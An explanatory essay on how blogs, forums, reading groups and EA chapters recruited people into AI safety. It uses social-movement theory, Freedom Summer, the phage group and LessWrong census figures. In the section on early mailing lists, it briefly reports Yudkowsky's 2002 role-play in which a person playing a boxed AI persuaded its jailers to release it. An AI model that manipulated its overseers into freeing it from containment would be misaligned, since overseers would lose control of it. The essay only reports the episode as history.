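# How online forums, student groups and reading groups recruited people into AI safety

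## What is a micromobilization context, and why would AI safety need one?

AI safety is a field of research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable future ones, from causing serious harm. Its researchers study how to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend, how to detect dangerous abilities before release, and how companies and governments should control the technology. For most of its short history, the field had few professors, few laboratories and no degree of its own, so many people entered it by other routes. For example, a student might read a blog post about the dangers of advanced AI, join a campus reading group that winter, go to a weekend workshop in the spring and start a job at a research organisation a year later.

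It is hard to tell which of these steps recruited her. She would not have heard of the problem without the blog post, but she might have forgotten the post within a month if the reading group had not met every week. The workshop or the job offer may have decided it. Or the later steps may have made little difference, because someone so taken with the post would have entered the field anyway. Social scientists call this last possibility a selection effect, in which the people who enter a setting already differ from others and an observer mistakes that difference for an effect of the setting.

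Many of AI safety's early members came from two communities, the rationalist community and effective altruism (EA). The rationalist community formed around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and their readers' meetups. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing on Overcoming Bias in 2006 about how people reason badly and might reason better, and Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009. He had earlier co-founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he often wrote about the risks of advanced AI. EA is a movement that tries to find and take the actions that do the most good. It took shape in Oxford around 2010, when its supporters mostly discussed giving to effective charities in poor countries, and AI risk is now one of its main causes. Student and local groups, called EA chapters, promote the movement.

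### The term in research on social movements

The sociological vocabulary for such places comes from the study of protest. In 1982 William Gamson, Bruce Fireman and Steven Rytina published *Encounters with Unjust Authority*, a book on what they called micromobilization. They wanted to know how people who have only just met come to defy someone in charge, so they staged the situation. Members of the public came in small groups to what they thought was a paid research session, run by a company the sociologists had invented. A coordinator had them discuss a man whose private life had cost him his business, then pressed them to speak on camera as if his conduct offended them, so that an oil company could use the tapes in court. To explain why some groups rebelled and others went along, the sociologists looked at whether members built loyalty to one another during the session, stopped deferring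 to the coordinator and came to see the request as an injustice. McAdam, McCarthy and Zald report in *Social Movements*, a 1988 survey of the field, that people who had taken part in collective action before were more likely to end up in the rebellious groups.

All this happened in one sitting among strangers, whereas a reading group meets for a term. Over the following years, sociologists connected these small encounters to larger questions. Gamson (1985), in *Goffman's legacy to political sociology*, drew on Erving Goffman's studies of everyday face-to-face behaviour to explain micromobilization and political consciousness. Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, proposed "frame alignment", the process that brings a person's interests and beliefs into line with a movement's, to connect psychological accounts of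 joining with accounts that stress a movement's resources. Doug McAdam's chapter "Micromobilization Contexts and Recruitment to Activism" followed in 1988, and the settings in which recruitment happens became a subject of study in their own right.

In a survey published the same year, McAdam, John McCarthy and Mayer Zald defined a "micro-mobilization context" as "any small group setting" where "processes of collective attribution" combine with "rudimentary forms of organization" to produce mobilization for collective action. Collective attribution is the talk through which people work out together what is wrong, who or what is responsible, and whether acting could change it. They thought sociologists had studied either the individual joiner or broad forces such as industrialization, and had left out the level between them, where people decide to act.

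Their examples are mostly groups that existed for some other purpose. Early civil rights organisers worked through black churches, and mosques played a similar part in the first days of the Iranian Revolution. The student sit-ins of 1960 began with four friends talking in their dormitory rooms in Greensboro, North Carolina. Women who had got to know each other through civil rights and New Left work started the women's liberation movement.

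McAdam and colleagues give three reasons why such groups help. Collective attribution is most likely where people already talk to each other. The group also has leaders and means of communication, so a shared opinion can turn into a plan. And it has what they call solidary incentives, the friendship, respect and sense of belonging that people get from taking part. These matter because of the free-rider problem, which the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965: if a movement wins a benefit for everybody, each person gains by staying at home while others do the work. An organiser who can make joining the movement part of belonging to the group does not have to invent a new reward for every recruit.

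AI safety has this free-rider problem. If its researchers avert a disaster, everyone benefits, including the many people who never thought about the risk. For years it also had what McCarthy called an infrastructure deficit, a shortage of the groups and networks through which organisers could reach people. Readers who worried about advanced AI in 2008 lived far apart and had no workplace, profession or neighbourhood in common. Students were better prospects for recruitment. The 1988 survey identifies the growth of universities, which house large numbers of young people together for years, as a source of recurring student movements.

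### Movements in science

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, applied this way of thinking to scholars. They asked when a new school of thought is likely to emerge, gain prestige and some institutional stability. They combined research on social movements with the sociology of ideas and the social study of science, and studied both successful and failed movements. Sociologists still assign the article. The University of Arizona's *Science Knowledge Innovation Reading List 2026* (2026) includes it alongside Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and Ludwik Fleck's *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact*.

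Scientific/intellectual movements, or SIMs, are "collective efforts to pursue research programs or projects for thought" against resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community. That wording appears in Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog post that examines the article's account of causation. The article adds six features, which Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, sets out:

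- The core participants share a more or less coherent programme for intellectual change and know that they share it.
- Their practices clash with what the surrounding field expects.
- The movement is therefore political, since it seeks to change who holds positions, power and attention.
- Its members act together in an organised way.
- It lasts for a finite period.
- Its aims can range from raising a neglected topic to redrawing the boundaries of a field.

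AI safety fits most of this definition. Its members wanted computer scientists to take up a topic that most of them ignored, and in the 2000s many AI researchers regarded worry about superhuman machines as premature or as science fiction. The definition requires resistance of this kind. A reader's notes on the article, *R5* (2023), explain that a group whose ideas meet no opposition doesn't need a movement and is simply doing ordinary research. By that standard, some work that began in AI safety and that the rest of the field now accepts would no longer belong to a movement.

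AI safety fits the 2005 theory less well in two ways. According to the same notes, the movements the theory describes differ from ordinary social movements partly because their leaders are likely to be high-status intellectuals and the general public may never notice their goals. Yudkowsky held no university post, although the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell later gave the subject academic standing. AI safety also includes people who want new laws and changes in how companies behave, and in this respect it resembles a political campaign as much as a school of thought.

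The theory has four propositions about what makes a movement more or less likely to succeed, other things being equal. One is that movements are more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals object to the main intellectual trends of their day. Another is that movements are more likely to succeed when structural conditions give them access to key resources, such as jobs, money, prestige and places to publish. A third is that success depends on how well participants frame the movement's ideas to match the concerns of people in the field.

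The remaining proposition, the article's third, is about recruitment: "The greater a SIM's access to various micromobilization contexts ..." A movement needs new members, and it can win them only where its representatives meet people who might join. Muehlhauser's version replaces the technical term with a description: "local sites at which SIM representatives can have sustained contact with potential recruits". Sustained contact means repeated interaction between the same people over weeks or longer.

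Understanding Society takes laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments as examples from the article. It explains that an advocate who gains a position of influence in one of them can then win over other scholars there. *R5* singles out departments and laboratories with links to graduate programmes. This makes sense because a doctoral student spends years in one place, has not yet chosen a speciality, and depends on a supervisor for advice, references and often money. Conferences and retreats are weaker examples because most last only a few days. They provide sustained contact only if the same people keep coming back or stay in touch in between.

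In McAdam, McCarthy and Zald's 1988 account, people who already belong to a group persuade one another to act, and their loyalty to one another carries over to the movement. The concept had changed a good deal by 2005, when Frickel and Gross described a representative of an existing movement meeting outsiders one by one. AI safety has both kinds of setting. A course that teaches strangers about AI risk fits the later account. An EA chapter whose members came together over charity and then also took up AI risk is much closer to the black churches and the Greensboro dormitory.

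Neither account yields a measurement. Understanding Society argues that the 2005 article contains very little about concrete mechanisms, and that "general theory" is too large a name for some generalizations about conditions that help or hinder a movement. This matters for recruitment because several explanations could fit the claim that movements with more contexts do better. One is the reverse explanation, in which a movement that is already succeeding gets its people appointed to departments and so gains contexts. The cases in the article cannot easily separate these explanations. Frickel and Gross also followed a school of sociology that treats the acceptance of an idea as the outcome of social processes. Success in their theory therefore doesn't depend on being right, and their propositions do not address whether AI is dangerous.

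The theory had reached AI safety by July 2014, when Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, interviewed Frickel about it for the institute's website. Muehlhauser presented the four propositions as a starting point, not the result of a comprehensive study, and asked who might use such research. Frickel answered that the most obvious users were academic experts who want to change the direction of research in their own field. He called the belief that the best new ideas drive science "largely mistaken". He thought ideas succeed when their champions organise, build networks and find allies. He also said that the theory was "still under development" as a recipe for building such movements, and that case studies like those published so far could not yield general conclusions. He wanted explicit comparisons between disciplines, countries and periods.

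The two men never discussed AI in the interview or returned to the proposition about recruitment. The interview is good evidence that the head of one of the field's oldest organisations knew the theory and thought it worth his readers' time, but it is no evidence that he or anyone else designed a course or student group with it in mind. People who run such groups can decide to meet weekly without knowing the theory.

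### What a site can do for a newcomer

If the theory does not explain how a recruitment site works, it helps to separate the things such a site might do. Sociologists of protest have also moved towards separating the parts of recruitment. Ward's *Social Movement Micromobilization* bases its definition of micromobilization on two lines of research, one on how organisations try to recruit and influence people and the other on the separate steps by which a person comes to take part. Ward argues that social ties sort people differently at different steps. For a research field, five functions cover most of what a recruitment site might do.

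| Function | What changes for the newcomer | What would show that the site did it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Learns that the problem exists and that people work on it | Had not come across the idea elsewhere |
| Persuasion | Comes to think the problem real and worth working on | Holds different views before and after |
| Personal ties | Gets to know members and expects to see them again | Stays in touch with particular people and acts on their advice |
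| Training | Acquires the knowledge and skill that the work requires | Can do work that was out of reach before |
| Job or credential | Gets a post, a grant or a mark of competence that employers trust | Would not have got the position without it |

Persuasion and personal ties correspond closely to the collective attribution and solidary incentives of the 1988 survey. Training and credentials have no real counterpart there, because a person can join a march without training. But someone may be convinced that AI is dangerous, have a dozen friends in the field and still be unable to contribute to its research. Training here includes socialization, in which a newcomer learns a group's vocabulary, its canon and its judgement of what counts as good work. Much of that is hard to learn alone.

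A good doctoral programme performs all five functions in one place. On the student's route, different organisations perform them, and she can drop out between any two. She may like the post and never find the reading group, or enjoy the reading group and fail to get into the workshop. The people running each stage also see only part of the route, and may credit their own stage with what happened at the others.

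Some of these functions are also easier for an outsider to check than others. Jobs leave a record, but evidence of persuasion has to come from people's own accounts, often given years later and after they have joined. Selection bias is worst where a programme rejects many applicants. A workshop that admits only the strongest candidates will have impressive alumni even if it teaches them nothing, so a list of where they now work is not enough by itself to show that the training helped. Personal ties cause a different problem, because someone who already has friends in the field is more likely both to attend a meeting and to stay, whatever happens there.

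## What is the evidence that people are recruited through personal contact?

When sociologists began asking members of protest movements how they had joined, most named someone they already knew. Until the 1970s, many social scientists had explained protest by the psychology of protesters. They expected isolated, alienated or frustrated people to join movements, so they studied personalities and grievances.

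In *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson compiled published figures on how members of various religious and political movements had first made contact, and added Snow's fieldwork on Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement then spreading in the United States. About four in five of the members in Snow's sample had come in through a friend, relative or acquaintance, as had most members of the other movements. The exception was Hare Krishna, whose devotees approached strangers in public places.

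They argued that somebody who knows a member is more likely to hear of the movement and be invited. Whether she accepts, in their account, depends on her other ties, because a spouse, an employer or sceptical friends can hold her back. They also concluded that a movement should grow more slowly if it cuts its members off from outsiders, because it then has to recruit strangers, whereas members who keep their outside friendships always have new people to approach.

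Figures like these describe only the people who joined, so they can't show whether an invitation from a friend works better than one from a stranger. If friends made four in five of all invitations, four in five joiners would come through friends even if both kinds of invitation worked equally well. To compare them, one needs to know how many people friends and strangers invited, as well as how many of those people joined.

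*Networks of Faith* (Stark and Bainbridge, 1980) reports that Mormon missionaries who knocked on doors without an introduction won about one convert per thousand attempts. When a Mormon friend or relative of the prospect hosted the meeting at home, about half converted. Friendship probably does not account for all of the difference, because the people Mormons invited to meet the missionaries had presumably already shown some interest.

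### The applicants who went to Mississippi and the ones who stayed home

The best-known study with a proper comparison group concerns Freedom Summer. In 1964 civil rights organisations asked college students, most of them white northerners, to spend the summer in Mississippi registering black voters and teaching in temporary schools. The work was dangerous, and Klansmen murdered three civil rights workers in June as the project was starting.

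McAdam used the application forms of 720 people who went and 241 who withdrew after applying. All of them had wanted to go enough to apply, so the people who withdrew are a much better comparison group than the general public. The forms also recorded social ties before anyone had gone, because applicants listed people whom the organisers should keep informed about their summer, and some listed other applicants.

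The participants differed from the people who stayed home mainly in that they belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had stronger and more extensive ties to other participants. McAdam wrote in *Freedom Summer* (1988), in a passage reproduced in Milan's *Activism and social linkages* (2017), that the volunteers were "not appreciably more committed" to the project, but that their ties to it put them in a better position to act. Many years later, he found that the volunteers who were still politically active were the ones with stronger organisational affiliations and continuing ties to other activists.

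McAdam argues that strong belief in a movement's values disposes a person to act, while past activism and supportive friends provide the "pull" that gets her to do so. He meant this to apply to high-risk or high-cost activism, as distinct from low-cost acts such as signing a petition, which a passer-by may do without knowing anyone involved. Leaving a degree or a job to work on AI safety carries no physical danger, but it is high-cost, so on McAdam's argument friends in the movement should matter.

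The study provides less evidence about the steps before the application. Its subjects had all heard of the project, sympathised with it and applied. This had already screened out people who did not care about civil rights, which helps explain why attitudes predicted little. Researchers surveyed one class of college students over six years, from before college until after it, and found that predisposition strongly predicted how active each student became, contrary to the usual finding that it matters little. The two results are compatible if conviction determines who considers joining and personal ties determine who follows through.

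McAdam returned to the data with Ronnelle Paulsen in *Specifying the Relationship between Social Ties and Activism* (1993). They criticized earlier researchers for counting ties without examining what the ties did, and for overlooking how many relationships influence a person at once. A student might have a roommate who was going to Mississippi and a mother who was terrified. Applicants under 21 needed a parent's permission, so the mother's refusal could keep the student from going.

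In McAdam and Paulsen's account, recruitment begins when someone invites the recruit and she sees a possible link between taking part and an identity she already holds, such as Christian, teacher or socialist. She then talks it over with the people whose opinions sustain that identity. If they approve, she is likely to take part, but if they object, she has to choose between them and the movement. Knowing an activist therefore helps only when the relationship supports an identity that matters to the recruit and connects that identity to the cause. Once McAdam and Paulsen took identity and organisational ties into account, a close friendship with a participant had little effect of its own. This suggests that a church group or a student society may recruit more effectively than an equally close friendship with no shared purpose.

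Kitts (2000), in *Mobilizing in Black Boxes*, uses the term "multivalence" for the tendency of social ties to inhibit participation as well as promote it. Kitts sorts the proposed mechanisms into three types. A friend may tell a recruit about an event (information), make joining feel like something someone like her would do (identity), or offer approval that she would lose by staying away (exchange). Counting a recruit's friends inside the movement doesn't distinguish these mechanisms, and it misses friends outside the movement who disapprove. It also treats every tie as positive, although people sometimes avoid a cause because of who belongs to it.

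None of these studies assigned friends at random, so two friends who both went to Mississippi may have shared a seriousness that the forms did not capture. An experiment in Hong Kong gives stronger evidence of causation. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) paid randomly chosen university students to attend a large annual protest march, and varied how many of each student's peers received the same offer. The students they paid were more likely to march again the following year without payment, but only if enough of their peers had also received the offer. The march took an afternoon and everybody in the city already knew about the cause, so the experiment is better evidence of how a group keeps people than of how it finds them.

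### How scientists form groups

The classic study of recruitment to a new research field is about the phage group, whose newcomers gained skills and colleagues at the same time. The group was named after its model organisms, bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. *Phage group*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes it as an informal network around Max Delbrück, a physicist turned biologist, that played a large part in the origins of molecular biology.

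Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, divided the network's growth into four stages. At first, a few scattered people were interested in the same problem. They then began to correspond with and visit one another. In the third stage, which Mullins called a cluster, members worked side by side in a few places and trained students. Finally, the field became a specialty that could survive without its founders.

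The phage group's founders made its later stages possible in several ways. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded colleagues to concentrate on the same few viruses, so that each laboratory's results would be relevant to the others. From 1945 the group ran a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, where outsiders learned its techniques. The teachers hoped that people would leave as members of the group, or at least able to follow its work. Newcomers also picked up the group's standards and sense of fun.

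In Mullins's model, people enter a field through apprenticeship. A student learns which problems are worth solving and what a convincing experiment looks like from a particular person, who then helps her find a post, where she trains others. Contact alone does not produce a field. According to the summary of his model in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, a cluster needs a research programme to succeed, and most groups fail. Successful clusters also break up, because their students do well enough to get positions elsewhere.

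The phage group case has a weakness much like that of the early recruitment studies. Historians study the group because it succeeded, and six of the ten scientists listed in Kris Yotam's wiki won Nobel Prizes. There may have been other groups with a charismatic leader and an excellent summer school that nobody remembers.

Randall Collins has a theory of why meeting in person matters. In *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998) and *Interaction Ritual Chains* (2004), he treats a good seminar as a ritual in the same sense as a religious service. The participants are physically together, know who belongs, attend to the same thing, and share a mood. As the talk goes on, attention and mood strengthen each other. People leave with an attachment to the group, a confidence and drive that Collins calls emotional energy, and a respect for ideas or texts that represent the group to them when they are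 alone. The energy fades, so they look for the next meeting. Collins thinks even a solitary writer draws on such encounters, since she imagines the reactions of people she has met.

His evidence is a set of charts linking teachers, pupils and rivals among philosophers in Greece, China, India, Japan, the Islamic world and Europe over more than two thousand years. Eminent philosophers had more links to other eminent philosophers than minor ones did. This fits his theory, but the charts don't show rituals taking place. Later writers also took more trouble to record the pupils of famous teachers, so more of those links survive. Part of the pattern is a selection effect, because able students seek out famous teachers, who can choose among them.

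In *Hot Spots and Hot Moments in Scientific Collaborations and Social Movements* (2012), John Parker and Edward Hackett examined the Resilience Alliance, a network of ecologists and other researchers who study how much disturbance an ecosystem can absorb before it becomes something different. Its members worked at institutions in several countries and gathered for short, intense meetings in remote places, often islands. Parker and Hackett argued that the trust and excitement of these meetings encouraged people to share half-formed ideas and gave them the confidence to defend those ideas against sceptics when they got home.

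They also found that the bonds that helped members to be creative made them less likely to doubt one another, and made doubts harder to deal with when somebody raised them. Growth was another threat, because a larger and more varied group could lose the closeness that had produced its early successes.

Parker (2026), in *Island Time*, draws on fifteen years of fieldwork with the network and stresses faith, solidarity, fun and episodes of complete absorption in shared work. Some of this was deliberate. In *Case Study and Methods* (2025), a chapter of the book, Parker describes how the alliance's leader, the ecologist C. S. "Buzz" Holling, had developed his own theory of group interaction in earlier collaborations and kept using its methods there. The fieldwork provides unusually close evidence of what happens in such meetings, but it covers one successful network, and many of the participants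 were already established researchers. It is therefore better evidence of how meetings bind and energise scientists than of how they attract them.

### Strangers, refusals and memories

Studies still commonly sample only people who took part. Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The missing link in the diffusion of protest*, used data on more than 7,000 participants in 48 European demonstrations to study who asks whom to come, and proposed conformity as the mechanism. The sample is large, but it excludes people who turned down an invitation.

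For *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed residents of a Dutch community, not only demonstrators, about a 1983 peace demonstration. About 75% sympathised with it, about 60% both sympathised and had heard from the campaign in some way, 10% intended to go, and about 4% went. Most of the sympathisers who didn't go had therefore heard from the campaign, which a survey of the crowd could not have shown. Beyerlein and Hipp's *A Two-Stage Model for a Two-Stage Process* also separates being willing to protest from actually protesting. It examines how "biographical availability", meaning freedom from commitments such as a full-time job or small children, relates to each.

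Another problem is that researchers often ask about ties after people have joined. By then members have made friends in the movement, and they can easily misremember a friend they met at the second meeting as the reason they attended the first. People also simplify their pasts to make a coherent story. The Freedom Summer forms avoid this problem because applicants filled them in beforehand. McAdam and Paulsen's 1993 reanalysis avoids it only partly, because it also used a follow-up survey that applicants answered about twenty years later.

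James Jasper and Jane Poulsen challenged the emphasis on personal contact more directly in *Recruiting Strangers and Friends* (1995), which compared activists in the animal rights and anti-nuclear movements. The anti-nuclear protesters had more often come through friends and earlier activism, as network research predicts. Many animal rights activists had no such connections and had looked for a group to join after something they saw or read outraged them. Jasper and Poulsen called this a moral shock, an event or piece of information so upsetting that it inclines people to act even if they know no one in the movement. Activists can produce such shocks deliberately, for example with a photograph of a laboratory animal. The photograph works because viewers already hold beliefs about cruelty and innocence, so recruiters have to find strangers who share those beliefs.

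An accident can also lead strangers to organize together. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and protest groups formed in four nearby communities. In two of them, activists mostly relied on existing friendships, and many had protested before. In the other two, people who had not known each other formed alliances over a common grievance.

Sociologists of religion have also argued that a lack of ties can make a person easier to recruit. *Patterns of Movement Recruitment* contrasts this idea, called structural availability, with the view that dense networks produce movements. A student who has just moved to a new city, for example, has free evenings and no friends to talk her out of a new commitment. The two views are partly compatible because they concern different relationships. Snow and his co-authors argued in 1980 that ties to members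 draw a person in, while ties to people who object keep her out. Someone with few ties of either kind may therefore be hard to reach but easy to persuade.

Ward (2016), in *Rethinking Social Movement Micromobilization*, reviewed this literature and found conceptual, empirical and methodological weaknesses despite the large number of studies. He focused on a popular model he calls "affinity-initiated", in which people first sympathise with a cause and later steps determine which sympathisers take part. Ward argues that ties matter differently at different steps. This would help explain several of the disagreements above, because people may not need a friend to learn about a cause, but a friend may still be decisive in whether they give up a summer to it. The order of the steps is also open to question, since the sociologist Ziad Munson found activists who joined before they held the movement's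 beliefs.

### What to expect of a movement that meets mostly online

People can find a blog without knowing anyone who reads it. The strangers in Jasper and Poulsen's study are probably the closest precedent. An essay arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone may affect readers much as laboratory photographs affected animal lovers, if they already find such arguments convincing. A movement with a widely read blog should therefore have little trouble finding sympathisers, many of whom will live in places where nobody else shares their concern.

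The Dutch study suggests that most of them will go no further. McAdam's account also implies that personal contact should matter more when the step is more demanding. Leaving a comment takes a few minutes, but changing a degree course takes years and may need the patience of parents, a partner or a supervisor who may think the idea absurd. If so, readers with a friend in the movement, or a place in a group that meets, should be much more likely to take up the work than readers who agree just as strongly but have no such ties. If both groups took it up equally often, personal contact would matter less to AI safety than it did to Freedom Summer.

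That comparison has to be between people who agree with the ideas to the same degree. The readers who care most will travel furthest to a meetup and make friends there, so a simple survey of people in the field would overstate the importance of friendship. It might also overstate the importance of reading, because people may remember an essay clearly but forget the acquaintance who sent it.

Online contact can also become personal contact. Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson counted new ties between recruiters and former strangers as well as old friendships, and people who answer each other's posts for months may come to trust one another. Collins would expect the attachment to be weaker than among people in the same room, because in his theory physical presence helps attention and mood to build. As in other groups, if members of an online community make most of their friends inside it, they will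 have fewer outsiders to invite, and the community will depend more on strangers who find the writing by themselves.

Even if Collins is right, members of a movement do not need to live near one another. Phage researchers from different universities met at Cold Spring Harbor in the summer, and the Resilience Alliance held its scattered members together through occasional meetings. An online movement could do the same with a few retreats or workshops a year. Parker and Hackett's warning would then apply to it too, perhaps more strongly, because newcomers would be making friends and judging the movement's arguments during the same few days.

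## How did Overcoming Bias and LessWrong turn readers into participants?

Before Overcoming Bias, people who wanted to discuss superhuman machines did so on mailing lists. The Extropians list, which began in 1991, drew people who hoped technology would free humans from ageing and other biological limits. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all posted to it. Around 2000 Yudkowsky started a narrower list, SL4, named for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised to rank people by how strange a future they could discuss calmly. The scale ran from comfort with the technology of the day to comfort with minds far more intelligent than any human's.

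The list's name worked as an entry requirement. Yudkowsky meant the list for people who already accepted that such a future was possible, so they could go straight to the hard questions. In 2002 he held two typed conversations in which he played an AI locked in a computer. Each time, the jailer was played by someone from the mailing lists who had insisted that nothing could persuade him to let the AI out. Both jailers let him out. Yudkowsky has never published the conversations.

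A mailing list like this is good at keeping members, because the same people answer one another for years, but bad at attracting new ones. A newcomer has to know that it exists, subscribe, and then receive dozens of messages from the middle of other people's arguments. A member who wants to interest a friend has no obvious page to send.

Overcoming Bias, which began in November 2006 with the support of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, solved most of these problems. Anyone could read a post or link to it without joining anything. The subject also attracted many people who would never have subscribed to a list about superintelligence but were happy to read about why they misjudged risks or clung to bad arguments. Yudkowsky wrote there almost daily for about two years. He had come to think that people would not reason well about advanced AI until they reasoned better in general,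 so he wrote essays on everyday thinking to prepare readers for his essays on AI.

For LessWrong's first couple of months, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked contributors not to discuss advanced AI, so that the topic would not take over the site while its users' habits were still forming. LessWrong also let any registered reader who earned a few points publish a post, whereas Overcoming Bias had a handful of regular authors and a crowd of commenters.

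### Finding the site

The best record of how readers arrived is a survey that LessWrong users have run among themselves, on and off, since 2009. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote for LessWrong before starting the blog Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten), ran the early surveys, and others took over. *The LessWrong Community Census*, the site's index of the surveys, gives their main purpose as having some data "with which to learn and argue". The survey had 166 respondents in 2009, 3,083 in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023.

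The survey respondents are volunteers, and about three quarters of those in 2023 found the survey on LessWrong itself. Someone who read two essays and never returned had almost no chance of being counted. According to *2022 Survey Results*, nearly half of that year's 186 respondents had also taken the Astral Codex Ten survey. The figures therefore describe people who stayed, and they make every later step look more common than it is among everyone who has visited the site.

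In 2023 the organiser, who uses the name Screwtape, asked how people had found LessWrong and separated out those who had been in the community for five years or less.

| How they found LessWrong | All respondents | In the community five years or less |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 28.5% | 21.5% |
| A link on Slate Star Codex or Astral Codex Ten | 16.3% | 18.5% |
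| A friend | 11.1% | 12.9% |
| A link on another blog | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| There since the Overcoming Bias days | 7.8% | 1.3% |
| A search engine | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| An effective altruism site | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| A favourable news story | 1.0% | 1.7% |

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a novel that Yudkowsky published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. Harry, raised by an Oxford scientist, arrives at the school of magic determined to run experiments on magic. Yudkowsky posted the chapters on a fan fiction site under the pen name "Less Wrong", so every page carried the blog's address. The novel has been the blog's largest single source of readers in nearly every census. It still came first among recent arrivals who answered more than eight years after it was finished.

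The novel brought readers back for new chapters over several years and taught them much of the site's vocabulary through a character they liked, which essays could not do as easily. It also filtered them. Readers who finished a very long book about a boy who lectures his teachers on probability probably enjoyed that sort of talk, while the many people who found Harry insufferable tended to give up early and never reach the blog.

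About one respondent in nine named a friend, whereas in the old studies of religious and political movements about four in five members had come in through someone they knew. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Snow and his co-authors counted people who had joined a movement, and the census counts people who found a website. A reader whose friend recommended the novel would also probably have ticked the novel. Memory is another problem, since four of the people who said they had been around for five years or less also said they had been there since Overcoming Bias, which was impossible. Even so, the gap is too wide for these errors to explain. Most of LessWrong's readers, like the animal rights activists in Jasper and Poulsen's study, arrived as strangers who had liked something they read.

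### Reading the Sequences

Readers who followed the links found writing that regular users expected one another to know. Its core is the Sequences, several hundred essays that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009, mostly on Overcoming Bias, and grouped by theme. MIRI published an edited version as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in 2015. The essays are short and link to earlier ones, so a reader who clicks on an unfamiliar phrase ends up two or three essays back.

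The essays begin with ordinary errors in reasoning. An early theme is that a belief should lead its holder to expect some experiences and not others, so a belief that fits every possible outcome is of little use. Other essays cover Bayesian probability theory, how people defend conclusions they reached for other reasons, and evolution as an example of a process that produces clever designs without wanting anything. The essays on AI draw on all of this. A reader who has accepted that evolution can design an eye without caring about animals is ready for the argument that a machine could be extremely good at reaching a goal without caring about people.

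Newcomers who read through the Sequences learn how the group talks, much as a doctoral student does in the first year of a seminar. They learn what counts as a good objection and which arguments others regard as settled. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 38% said they had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and nearly half had read at least three quarters. Only 9% had never looked at them. These figures are high for such a long body of writing, but people who fill in a long community survey are also more likely to have done the reading.

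The canon also keeps people out. It takes months to read, so it suits students and others with free evenings. One man wrote nearly all of it, so a reader who distrusts him has no other introduction to the material. Philosophers and psychologists may recognise old ideas from their own fields under new names, with few references to earlier work, and may well decide that the site has nothing to teach them. The community then loses the sort of reader best placed to correct it.

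The site has since made it easier for newcomers to get started. *Open Thread Autumn 2025* (2025), a seasonal page for brief comments, invites them to introduce themselves and say how they found LessWrong. It points them to highlights from the Sequences rather than the full set, and suggests looking for a nearby meetup.

### Commenting, karma and posting

A reader first participates publicly by writing a comment. Other LessWrong users vote it up or down, and the votes add up to a score called karma. Comments with high scores appear first, and each user accumulates a total. Since the site's relaunch in 2018, votes from users with more karma have counted for more. Since 2022, readers have been able to vote separately on whether a comment is a good contribution and whether they agree with it. The staff added the second vote because people had been using one vote for both purposes, so a well-argued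 but unpopular comment could end up ranked low.

New users can quickly learn the group's manners from these scores and from seeing what others are praised for. In the comments under the 2023 census results, which are typical, one reader noticed that a percentage came to 100.9, and Screwtape admitted and corrected the mistake. Others proposed a better kind of chart and disputed whether reported IQ scores had really fallen since 2016. Two people argued about whether someone who sees a ghost should believe in ghosts or conclude that he is hallucinating. Readers can see that regular users are pleased when a stranger finds an error and will discuss an odd question at length if the discussion is careful.

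Many readers never post or comment. Of the people who answered in 2023, 23% had never registered an account, 20% had an account but had never written anything, 22% had written comments but no post, and 35% had published a post. Among those who reported their karma, the mean was about 935 and the median was 20. A small group had earned most of the karma and, because votes were weighted by karma, had most of the influence over what other people saw.

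Karma therefore selects people who can bear to have their remarks graded publicly. It also rewards, at least partly, people whose opinions the existing users already share. The separate agreement vote was an attempt to limit this, but nobody outside the staff can easily tell how well it works, since users who dislike a conclusion tend to find fault with the argument too. In the census, 89% of respondents were male at birth, 79% were white and not Hispanic, and more than half worked or studied in computing. This doesn't show that the voting drove other people away, because the Harry Potter fans who like probability and the programmers who read blogs may have been just as skewed before any of them voted. Separating the two explanations would require data on who arrived and who left, and the census reaches only those who remained.

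Once a year, LessWrong users also review posts that are more than a year old, and the site features about fifty of them prominently. The organisers hope this identifies lasting value better than the votes of the first few days, when people reward what is witty or topical. Newcomers who read the winners get a more considered idea of what the group admires.

In 2018 the LessWrong team opened the Alignment Forum, a separate and narrower forum for research, which replaced a small discussion site that MIRI had run for mathematical work. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post directly. Their posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment, and members can promote good comments and posts from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. A student with no academic position can therefore post an objection under a professional researcher's post, and if it is good, the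 researcher's colleagues will see it. In an academic field, she would usually have to wait for a conference or ask a supervisor to introduce her. However, the approval rule makes it harder to participate for someone who doesn't know what the members regard as a good contribution and has no one to ask.

LessWrong tightened its rules for new users in 2023. ChatGPT had brought in many people with theories about AI, many of whom had read nothing on the site, and the moderators did not want regular users to spend their time answering them. Since then, staff have checked a new user's first post or comment before it appears. They reject many, and publish rejected posts on a separate page, often with a brief reason. The site also limits how often users with low or negative karma can write. In 2025 the moderators added a rule on text written by chatbots, and they now reject most first posts that seem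 to come from one.

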